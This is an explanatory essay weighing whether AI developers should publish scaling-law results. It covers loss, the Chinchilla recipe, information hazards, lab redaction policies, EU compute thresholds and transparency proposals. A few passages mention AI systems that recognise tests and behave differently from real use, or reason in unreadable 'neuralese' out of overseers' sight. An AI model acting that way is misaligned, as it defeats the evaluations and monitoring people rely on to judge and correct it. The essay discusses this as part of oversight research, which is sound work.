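# Publishing or withholding AI scaling results: the risk of speeding up development against the need for oversight

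## What a scaling result is and who has published one

A scaling result is a finding about how the performance of an AI model changes when its developer uses more computing power, more data or a better method. It may be a formula based on hundreds of training runs, or a single internal error figure. Developers use such results to decide how to spend a training budget. Regulators, forecasters and safety researchers want them to predict how capable the next models will be. People disagree about whether to publish them, because a finding that helps a regulator predict capabilities may also help a rival company build a more capable system sooner.

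### Pretraining, loss and the scaling law

Pretraining is the first stage in building a language model. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable. Later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, build on the pretrained model, training it to follow instructions or reason at length.

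Loss measures how far off a model's predictions are. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, which is the same average uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

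Developers usually measure loss on text that the model has not seen in training. OpenAI uses its own internal code as that text. The loss depends on which text a developer chooses, because some text is easier to predict, and on how the developer splits it into tokens. A loss of 0.9 at one company and 0.8 at another therefore does not establish that the second company is ahead.

As models grow, loss falls in a regular enough way that researchers can fit a formula to it, and that formula is a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the form that has become standard:

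L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by its limited training data. The first shrinks as N grows and the second as D grows, at rates that depend on the exponents α and β. Researchers estimate the five constants by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, recording the final losses and finding the values that fit best, because nobody can derive them from theory.

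The gains from each step up in scale are modest. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted an earlier, simpler law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, in which doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by about 5 per cent. The finding was important because some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer could extrapolate from small, cheap models to large, expensive ones.

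A second formula estimates the computing power used in training. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, for each token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, and about twice as many operations to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so the training compute C is approximately 6ND for a model with N parameters and D training tokens, leaving out some smaller terms. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations.

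Put together, the two formulas yield a compute-optimal recipe, meaning the split of a fixed computing budget between model size and training data that gives the lowest loss. If C is fixed, a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. Make the model too small and the first penalty dominates; make it too large and the second one does. The minimum lies where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, and solving for N and D gives

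N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

When α and β are equal, the optimal model size and number of training tokens both grow with the square root of the compute budget, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. A developer has good reason to work this out beforehand because, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, it is typically feasible to train a very large model only once.

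A scaling law of this kind describes one method of training on one sort of data. Researchers also improve the method, for instance with a better architecture or cleaner text, and then reach the same loss with less computation. Algorithmic efficiency refers to how little computing power a given level of performance requires. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If a company has four times the hardware capacity for training that it had at that date, and its methods now need a third of the computation to reach any given loss, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. This calculation assumes that the saving is the same at every scale, which may not be true. An outsider who sees only that the company's loss has fallen cannot tell how much of the improvement came from hardware and how much from methods.

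### What a developer can reveal

People who argue about "publishing scaling results" often mean different things. The phrase covers at least five kinds of information, which differ in how much they would help a competitor. Method details, such as the architecture, the data mixture or the training settings, describe how to obtain a result. Progress figures show how far a developer has got without showing how it got there.

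| What the developer reveals | What an outsider learns | Group |
|---|---|---|
| That scaling works at all | Spending more on compute and data is likely to pay off | Method detail, in the broadest sense |
| The fitted curve | How fast loss falls as scale grows | Either, depending on what the curve relates to loss |
| The recipe | How to divide a budget between model size and data | Method detail |
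| Its present place on the curve | How good its best model is now | Progress figure |
| Its forecast for the next run | How good the next model should be, before training has finished | Progress figure |

Two of these are hard to group. One is the bare news that scaling works. It includes no settings or numbers, but it points competitors towards a strategy, and it may be the most useful thing to know for a company hesitating over a large investment. It therefore belongs with method details, although it has been public for years and can no longer be withheld. Any newer finding that a line of research is worth pursuing belongs there too.

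The fitted curve is harder to classify, because whether it is a method detail or a progress figure depends on its axes and on whether the constants are published with it. If a developer publishes the full law with its constants, anyone can carry out the minimisation above and obtain the recipe, so publishing the curve also discloses the recipe. If the developer plots loss against total compute only, the split between model size and data stays hidden. If it also gives compute in relative units, readers can see the slope of progress and very little else.

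Progress figures can also hint at method. A sudden drop in the loss of a company's models suggests to rivals that there is an improvement to find, even if they have no idea what it is. Rivals would still lack the architecture and the data mixture, though, and most arguments for and against publication differ greatly in strength between progress figures and details of method.

### From open publication to redaction

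Researchers published the early scaling laws as they would other scientific results. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues, working at OpenAI, published their exponents and constants, along with the range of model sizes (768 to 1.5 billion parameters), the optimiser, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and a description of the training text. They also concluded that, as computing budgets grow, most of the extra computation should go into larger models. By their estimate, a tenfold increase calls for a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as many tokens. Sam McCandlish, one of the study's two leaders, later co-founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. By November 2026 he was publicly defending that company's decision to withhold its own evidence, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

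Developers then trained larger and larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, later found that these models were far too large for their computing budgets. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the best split of a budget between model size and training data. In one method, they fixed a budget, trained models of several sizes that each used all of it, and plotted the final losses against model size. The losses formed a U-shaped curve, with the best size for that budget at its lowest point. They did this for nine budgets, the largest about one two-hundredth of Gopher's, and extrapolated the trend to larger budgets.

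All three methods suggested that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that model size should grow faster than training data as budgets rise. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this partly to the earlier work's use of the same training length and learning-rate schedule for every model. The loss partway through a long run is higher than a run planned to be that short would have reached, so training on less data looked less effective than it is. Many of the earlier models had also been very small.

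Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, against 60.0 per cent for Gopher, so the better split between parameters and tokens had improved performance without more training compute. The paper gave the fitted law, the recipe, and Chinchilla's number of layers, width, learning rate and batch size, which was full disclosure by later standards.

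*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* did not include everything an outsider would need to check the fit, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, had to reconstruct part of the underlying data. The recipe is usually summarised as about 20 training tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve a model to many users also has to pay for running it, so some developers now deliberately train small models, which are cheaper to run, far past the ratio. Knowing the public recipe is therefore not enough to know what a leading company does today.

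OpenAI changed its practice a year after the Chinchilla paper. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI attributed this to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Outsiders cannot tell from this how much weight each reason carried. Most later refusals are similarly hard to interpret, because a company would often withhold the same information to protect its lead as it would to avoid speeding up everyone else.

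The GPT-4 report did, however, include a plot of loss against compute, showing that a curve fitted to smaller models had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. The plot measured compute in units of GPT-4's own training compute, and the report gave the general form of the fitted law without its constants. In the terms used above, OpenAI published a progress figure and held back the method details. It also said that it planned to give further technical details to additional third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This is an early statement of confidential disclosure, in which selected outsiders receive information and accept limits on what they may pass on.

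Hindustan Times reported that frontier developers typically treat their pretraining measurements as trade secrets. When OpenAI released its log-perplexity figures, the newspaper found no comparable figures from other companies.

In November 2026 two leading developers made opposite choices about what to publish. METR, a nonprofit research group, had used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, on the ground that it could accelerate other developers. OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. It accepted that this would show competitors more clearly where it stood, because it judged shared safety measures to be more urgent. Which scaling results would help rivals so much that they should be withheld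 from the public, and how far can review by a few trusted outsiders make up for withholding them?

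## The case for withholding

People who favour withholding scaling results usually compare the date on which somebody will build an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe with the date on which researchers will know how to control such a system. They hope control comes first. If a publication brings the dangerous system forward by twelve months and control by two, the world loses ten months of safety margin, however good the science. The risk that information does harm by helping others build more capable AI sooner is called a capabilities hazard.

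Some findings help safety research without speeding up capability research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI pursue its designers' aims, had to decide whether its own theoretical results were of this kind. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error can be. It makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI would want everyone to have a safety result like that. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to discover the methods that can. A safety result of that sort might speed up capability research years later, and Soares thought it much less clear that MIRI should spread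 it. Scaling results are closer to capability research than either example, because developers can use a compute-optimal recipe to get a better model from the same budget.

### What the argument assumes

The comparison of dates matters only if safety research needs more time than it would otherwise get. Anthropic wrote in its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless. It also wrote that many of its most serious concerns might arise only in systems near human level, and that progress on them would be hard without such systems to study. If so, a month of delay would help safety research more late in development than early. Withholding would then matter most for results that speed up late development, which is also when regulators most want to see them.

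The case for withholding also depends on shared results shortening the time available. Anthropic's account of its origins offers some support for this. Several of its future founders worked out scaling laws in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3, which they justified partly by those results. So a scaling result can lead people to build a much larger model. But these people had found the result themselves, and how much a rival gains from reading about one would have to be measured.

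Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues put more weight on who receives a result in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. They reviewed how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear research handle dangerous findings, and drew lessons for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals human performance in all areas. Even if nine in ten of these companies are highly careful, the careless few may be the most likely to scale up and deploy a dangerous model, and publishing a result helps them too.

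Wasil and colleagues also expect publication policies to have only a small effect on when AGI arrives. They use this to argue that secrecy would not delay the benefits for long, but it equally weakens the claim that secrecy gives safety researchers more time. The remaining argument for withholding is that it may widen the lead of careful developers over careless ones, even if AGI arrives at about the same time. As Wasil and colleagues acknowledge, this works only if the careful developers are ahead.

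The case for withholding also assumes that a publication can't be recalled, whereas a developer that withholds a result now can still publish it later. Wasil and colleagues want developers to consider this asymmetry when they are deeply uncertain. Soares went further for MIRI's work, where he thought potentially very long delays were appropriate because it is so hard to predict which other ideas an insight will make possible.

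But withholding results also does irreversible harm. Soares conceded that the later MIRI releases a result, the less time others have to build on it, and the more likely it is that someone will have wasted effort finding it independently. Delay can make progress figures worthless, because a forecast of next year's models is no use to a regulator once those models are on sale.

### Ideas, data and attention

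Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards by the form the information takes, and three of his types matter here.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The nearest equivalents among scaling results are the constants of a fitted law, the data mixture and the training settings. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes showing that something can work is enough. News that a new training method keeps improving models at larger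 scales would be an idea hazard.

Drawing attention to information that is already public can create an attention hazard. Someone looking for a way to do harm has countless possibilities to search, and anyone who points out the potent ones saves them most of the search. Competitors in AI have a similar problem. A company with a hundred published techniques to choose from and enough compute to test ten of them at full scale would gain a great deal from hearing which one the market leader uses, even though that technique was already public.

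A developer therefore has to withhold different things for different types of hazard. It can reduce a data hazard by publishing a curve without the constants. This doesn't remove an idea hazard, because revealing that a method works is harmful even without numbers. With an attention hazard, even confirming a rumour may be harmful. Progress figures contain little data in Bostrom's sense, so if they are hazardous, it is mainly because they draw rivals' attention.

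Concealment can also alert rivals. Bostrom warned that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was withholding the cause of its recent acceleration, and METR said publicly that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as ETV Bharat reports. Rivals could conclude that there was something to find and look for it in methods or data.

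Bostrom catalogued possible harms in his paper but declined to weigh them against the benefits of openness. He did not argue for secrecy in general, and he thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist.

### Who has withheld, and on what grounds

MIRI went furthest in withholding its research. In November 2018 Soares announced that most of it would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI wanted to avoid speeding up AI capabilities, but it had other reasons too. Its researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Soares also doubted that half-formed theory was of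 much use to outsiders, and writing it up took time away from research.

Soares expected withholding to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit people and get criticism from other scientists, and for donors to tell whether its work deserved support. MIRI's decision is good evidence that the worry about hazards can be sincere, since the institute was giving up income and had no product to protect. It is a weaker precedent for withholding scaling results. Soares wrote that the worry matters less if existing deep learning methods are already close to AGI, because abstract theory would then have no time to influence capabilities. But scaling results offer a better recipe for those methods, which matters more the closer the methods are to AGI.

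MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described the policy as covering its research overall. Soares had attributed the policy's timing to circumstances at the time, including that money had become less of a constraint, so neither document is evidence of what MIRI does now.

Conjecture, an AI alignment company, wrote the most detailed rules for withholding. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers only information that could speed up AGI, and expressly excludes harm to the company's reputation. Staff mark each project as secret (known only to listed individuals), private (known only to certain groups) or public. A private project can become public only if all its members agree, along with a strong majority of the trusted people consulted outside the company. The presumed hazards range from code and techniques that train networks faster to attention hazards, such as letting outsiders know that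 Conjecture is interested in a technique already in the literature.

The policy also includes a simple calculation of how hard secrets are to keep. If each of n people independently keeps a secret with probability p, the chance that all of them do is p^n. With 30 people, that chance is 21 per cent if p is 95 per cent, and 74 per cent if p is 99 per cent. Leading developers have many more staff. With a thousand people, the chance would be only 37 per cent even if p were 99.9 per cent. Conjecture's answer was to tell very few people, even inside the company. It planned to review the rules every quarter, so the 2022 text may not describe its present practice.

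In 2023 Anthropic divided its research into work on capabilities and two kinds of work on alignment. It said that it generally did not publish the capabilities work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That statement was still on its website in July 2026, and the company's redactions that November are consistent with it. But in the same document Anthropic also committed to providing as much evidence as possible of the danger, and to sounding the alarm, if AI safety turns out to be an essentially unsolvable problem. That evidence could include figures on how fast its models are improving, which come from the capabilities work it generally withholds.

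In an interview with TIME in January 2023, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, urged his competitors to be more cautious and suggested that the industry might soon have to stop publishing its findings openly. He complained in part about "freeloaders" who read the shared research without adding to it, and he counted nation states among them.

Three years later, Hassabis described the change as having already happened. In an interview with Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he said there is "so much commercial pressure" that companies can no longer share some things as openly. He thought this was a shame but understandable, and added that slower AI progress might be a good thing. His prediction has therefore held up, but he attributed the change to competition and mentioned slower progress only as a possible side benefit.

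### The roadmap argument

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, explained the company's current reasoning in a post on 5 November 2026, which ETV Bharat reproduces. He began with the case for giving outsiders access, writing that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow, and that policymakers find it hard to judge that speed because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. Anthropic had therefore given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing and interviews with its researchers. METR was completely free to draw its own conclusions.

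McCandlish gave two reasons for not revealing exactly what drives the speed-up. The information is commercially sensitive, and sharing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right tradeoff, though it was still weighing the pros and cons. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

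This is a plausible argument for hiding the causes of acceleration. Anthropic's acceleration may come partly from how it organises research around its own AI systems, and a competitor could copy that without seeing any code. Bostrom calls this a template hazard, where one organisation imitates the processes or structure of another.

The argument is weaker for the size of the speed-up. METR says the redactions also limited how detailed its estimates of the acceleration could be. A competitor that had heard Anthropic's pace had grown by a factor of "around two" would be no closer to matching it after learning that the factor was, say, 2.3. An estimate divided by cause would be more useful to a competitor, because it would show which line of work had produced the gains. METR's full analysis did divide the gains among compute, data and algorithms, so Anthropic had a reason to cut some of those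 numbers, but that reason does not apply to a single overall figure.

Bostrom described a deeper difficulty, using military research as his example. Suppose that a country can keep its weapons secret for only about one generation before its enemy catches up. Inventing faster then brings both sides sooner to more destructive weapons without lengthening the country's lead, so it might be safer if it slowed its own research. AI companies leak in similar ways. People at leading laboratories told Albergotti that staff change employers so quickly that the research might as well be published, although Hassabis evidently believes that secrecy slows the spread of research. If the laboratory staff are even partly right, a developer that redacts its methods while accelerating only postpones the hazard. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its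 models more slowly, which is the step that follows from Bostrom's example.

### Telling a hazard from a trade secret

The main objection to the case for withholding is that different motives can lead to the same silence. McCandlish's two reasons lead to the same redactions, just as OpenAI's two reasons led to the same silence about GPT-4. Because silence is about equally likely under either motive, an outsider can learn almost nothing from it about which motive is behind it.

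Outsiders have historical grounds for suspicion. Bostrom himself observed that policies restricting information have often served special interests. In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to describe how firms obstruct risk management. Firms may influence which research takes place, control who sees the results, shape how far people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging a risk. They argue that AI developers may have incentives to do the same. Their remedies include outside risk assessments, safeguards for whistleblowers and weaker confidentiality protections.

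The comparison with tobacco companies is closest for figures on AI progress. A cigarette maker that hid evidence that its products caused cancer could not claim that publishing it would help anyone make deadlier cigarettes. Similarly, the public needs evidence that an AI developer's models are improving dangerously fast, and a rival can do little with it. But a rival could use a training recipe to build the dangerous product. Firms can exploit this difference by putting both kinds of information in one document and calling all of it hazardous.

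Defenders of withholding can rightly reply that the hazard may be real even when a company's motives are mixed. Whether a recipe would help a careless developer depends on the recipe and the developer, not on the profits of the company that withholds it. In Bostrom's scheme, the leak of a company's methods is an intellectual property hazard to that company, which loses ground to a competitor, and it may also be a development hazard to everyone if it leads to a dangerous technology. Commercial interest can also favour publishing, which, as Wasil and colleagues point out, helps companies gain investment and attract researchers.

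The reply shows that the hazard may be real, but it gives outsiders no reason to take a company's word for it, since the company would say the same thing if the hazard were imaginary. Outsiders have to look at what the company does in situations where concern about the hazard would lead it to act differently than another motive for withholding would.

| Situation | A developer that fears a hazard | A developer that guards only a trade secret |
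|---|---|---|
| A regulator asks to see the result in confidence | Agrees, because the regulator may be able to reduce the danger | Resists, because every additional reader may leak |
| A progress figure reveals nothing about method | Publishes it, even if it is alarming | Publishes it if it helps sales |
| An impressive result would point rivals to a method | Keeps quiet and forgoes the publicity | Announces it if the publicity is worth more than the secret |
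| The developer no longer uses a method | Still withholds it if weaker groups would benefit | Has little reason to hide it |

These tests are better at exposing a false claim than at confirming a true one. A company that refuses to show regulators what it calls too dangerous for the public badly damages its own argument. A company that does show them may be sincere, or it may have calculated that confidential disclosure would do it little harm and earn goodwill. Rules written in advance help, especially when people without a commercial stake apply them. Conjecture, for example, excludes reputational harm from consideration and consults outsiders, and Wasil and colleagues propose review boards drawn from a developer's safety and security teams.

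Anthropic's conduct in November 2026 is mixed evidence about its motives for redacting. It gave METR access to sensitive data and admitted its commercial interest, which a company trying to disguise a trade secret would have had reason to leave out. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. That gave it a strong motive to protect its methods but also a motive to advertise its progress, so the timing is weak evidence either way. METR has read the full text and could say which redacted passages would have helped a competitor, without revealing their contents.

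## The case for publishing

A developer that keeps a scaling result from its rivals also keeps it from forecasters, regulators and safety researchers. A rival with enough computing power can run similar experiments and may find the result again, but the other groups usually can't. Supporters of publication therefore argue that secrecy delays competitors for a while but leaves the people responsible for oversight uninformed for much longer.

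### What outsiders lose

Forecasters can still learn a good deal from models that are already on sale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looked for the values that best fitted the formula

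score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent, and α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because many of the models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the fit puts all the models on one scale, including pairs with no benchmark in common.

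On that scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and estimated that an AI system could then complete tasks that take people 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They acknowledge that such a forecast takes no account of what drives the trend, so it cannot show when the trend will change.

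The same method can detect a sudden acceleration, but it needs test results, which outsiders can usually get only after a model's release. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public learns of it. At 0.55 units a year, public data would trail the laboratories by 0.14 to 0.41 units, or up to three-quarters of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. If progress sped up, this gap would widen when forecasters most needed current data.

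Regulators have relied on scaling laws too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that governments could track the chips and energy going into a large training run, estimate roughly how capable the model would be, and prepare before anyone had tested it. Governments could also focus on the few companies able to afford such runs. This works less well once developers find other ways to improve models, such as training them to reason for longer. In early 2025 Caputo saw growing evidence that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller returns, though he noted that others disagreed. Regulators had no good way to check, and OpenAI's loss figures, which bear directly on the question, stayed private until November 2026.

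Safety researchers need to know what kind of system is coming as well as how capable it will be. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives an example in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written English, which people can read and check. A different architecture might let them reason in internal numbers that nobody can read, sometimes called neuralese. METR asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta whether they used such an architecture, and all four said no. Researchers preparing for the next generation of models would also like to know whether the approach looks promising at larger scales. Competitors would like to know this too, so publishing it would create an idea hazard as well as warn safety researchers.

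Other warnings carry less risk of this kind. If a company finds that its model can explain new ways of making biological weapons, biosecurity experts need to know about the ability, not the training settings. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who wants companies to disclose capabilities soon after they notice them. At present, safety information can come out even later than the model itself. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests.

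### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

A rule in the European Union's AI Act depends on a scaling result that the EU's regulators don't have. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The presumption is one of several ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk, but Caputo expects it to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU's AI Office cannot evaluate every model. Article 51 requires the European Commission to update the criteria as the technology advances.

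If the Commission reviews the compute threshold after two years, it will need to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and published estimates vary widely. When efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a training run at the threshold will after two years match an older run that used g² times as much compute.

The usual reference is a 2024 paper by Ho and others, who found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of capability fell by a factor of about 3 each year between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues' newer estimates are higher, though the researchers consider them broadly consistent with earlier work. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, puts the factor at 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. The table also includes a factor of 6 to illustrate an estimate somewhat above the traditional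 one.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Older run that a 10^25 run matches after two years | Time until a run of 10^24 operations matches today's 10^25 run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^25 (9 times the size) | 25 months |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^26 (36 times) | 15 months |
| 16 times | 2.56 × 10^27 (256 times) | 10 months |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^28 (3,600 times) | 7 months |

The Commission has about two years at the lowest rate, or seven months at the highest, before a developer can match today's threshold model with a tenth of the compute and stay well below the level that triggers the presumption. Efficiency gains may not be equally large at every scale, so the largest numbers in the middle column, such as 3,600, are the least trustworthy.

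The disagreement is partly about what to count. The traditional figure covers only pretraining, whereas MIRI's includes later stages of training. MIRI also measures catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute developers need to match a level of performance that somebody has already reached, and this may be faster than progress at the frontier. Newer models may also score well partly because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks, or because the models use more computation to reason when they answer. Outsiders have to separate these effects by studying released models, and they can only estimate the training compute for many of them.

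A developer can measure its own progress far better than outsiders can. It knows how much compute each of its models used, and it can train small models with last year's methods and this year's and compare the losses. Anthropic, for example, had enough data for METR to separate Anthropic's gains by cause. A developer could usefully publish how much compute it would need today to match its own model of two years ago. This is a progress figure, and its main risk is as an attention hazard.

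The right threshold depends on the law's aim, so even a precise value of g wouldn't be enough to set it. If the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, the threshold may have to rise as more companies can afford a run of 10^25 operations. The Commission would have to choose between these aims, and it would choose better if it knew how fast the thresholds they require were diverging.

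### Christiano's argument

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped start the evaluation team that later became METR, argued that sharing information about what language models can and cannot do significantly reduces the risks from powerful AI, though he accepted that it might also increase investment in AI.

His claim was narrower than a general defence of openness and mainly concerned language model agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task in many steps. He wanted evaluators to share their test tasks and methods, the results for particular agents, and descriptions of where agents did well or badly. He also wanted them to share small improvements in agent design that they couldn't easily separate from the results. His list consisted almost entirely of progress figures and included no methods for training the underlying models.

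Christiano gave several reasons why information about what models can do makes AI safer. A company that underestimates its models will spend too little on protecting them from theft. It may also wrongly believe that a model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust tests that the model can recognise. He expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, unless a serious accident came first. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

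He thought the harm from faster progress was real but much smaller than the benefits. Many people were already scaling up AI as fast as they could, so a few more enthusiasts would add little. People who build models also know their strengths from daily use, so published evaluations mostly inform everyone else. He estimated that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm, but called this a wild guess.

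Christiano thought publishing a test result would speed up development only a little, partly because he believed recent progress had come mainly from scale and more efficient models. In his view, that progress had depended little on researchers having a detailed picture of what models could do. But a compute-optimal recipe is an efficiency gain, so by his reasoning, publishing one would speed up development considerably more.

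He also questioned whether faster progress now is as harmful as it looks. People who invest early use up the easy improvements, which slows progress later. For work on agents, he guessed that a day gained now would give back half a day later, and he was sympathetic to any estimate between 0 and 0.9 of a day. He also guessed that a day for safety work is about twice as valuable once AI systems are very powerful. If r is the fraction of a day given back and v the relative value of a later day, each day of acceleration has a net effect of

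rv − 1

measured in present days. With r = 0.5 and v = 2 the result is zero, which fits his ambivalence about speeding up agents. With r = 0.9 the world gains 0.8 of a day, and with r = 0 it loses the whole day. Nobody has measured r, and the answer changes sign within the range he considered reasonable.

Readers raised several objections. One thought Christiano was wrong to regard agents as an unusually safe form of AI. Christiano liked that agents work through steps people can follow, but the critic expected developers to train them end to end by reinforcement learning, which would make them harder to audit. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, so the critic had a point. The critic still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and another reader noted that the case for sharing does not depend on agents being unusually safe.

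Another reader pointed out that giving up time early in AI development to gain time later assumes the later time will come. If the next large jump in capability were catastrophic, time gained afterwards would be worth nothing. Another concern was that an evaluator might discover a large improvement while trying to get the best performance out of a model. Christiano wanted people to weigh the costs and benefits of publishing, which would allow an evaluator to keep such a discovery private.

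The most practical objection was that companies might compete for the top score on a dangerous-capability test. The proposed remedy was to publish only the best result on each task across all the models tested. The evaluation team had already published something similar, the number of agents that completed each task. A regulator could apply the same idea to scaling results by publishing the industry's fastest rate of progress without naming the company.

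### Opening up the laboratories

Kokotajlo went further in 2025 because he worried about a more extreme kind of secrecy. He expected that the first company to build AGI would hide it for months while using it to automate its own research. A few dozen people would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and company leaders and selected government officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. He thought they would probably get it wrong, and that even if they got it right, they would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

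He once opposed openness because he thought it would start a race that someone careless would win. By 2025 he thought the race was largely happening anyway, and that announcing a milestone would not speed rivals up much.

His proposals would require companies to reveal a lot about their systems but very little about how they built them. Once its models reached certain benchmark scores, a company would publish its best internal results on every capability measure of interest. It would let at least ten thousand outside researchers use its internal models under close monitoring. It would also publish a safety case (a documented argument that it is not endangering the public) and let its employees criticise it without asking permission. He did not ask companies to publish training recipes, and he wanted to keep model weights (the trained parameters) away from terrorists. He expected the proposals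 to bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to checking the safety case and looking for misaligned behaviour. He was less sure of these particular measures than of the general argument.

A critic replied that even these measures would reveal a lot. Strong internal scores could point rivals to a fruitful line of research and help them raise money, and rivals with access could train their own models on the outputs. Another participant answered that these are good reasons for a company not to act alone, but that a rule binding every company has to be judged differently, by whether a company with a longer lead would spend the extra time on safety. If it would spend most of that time building the next model, shortening its lead does little harm.

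By July 2026 Kokotajlo was also asking for method details. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said he wanted companies to "basically publish everything about how they train AI models", though customers' data and conversations would stay private. This "total research transparency" is part of Plan A, his group's proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development.

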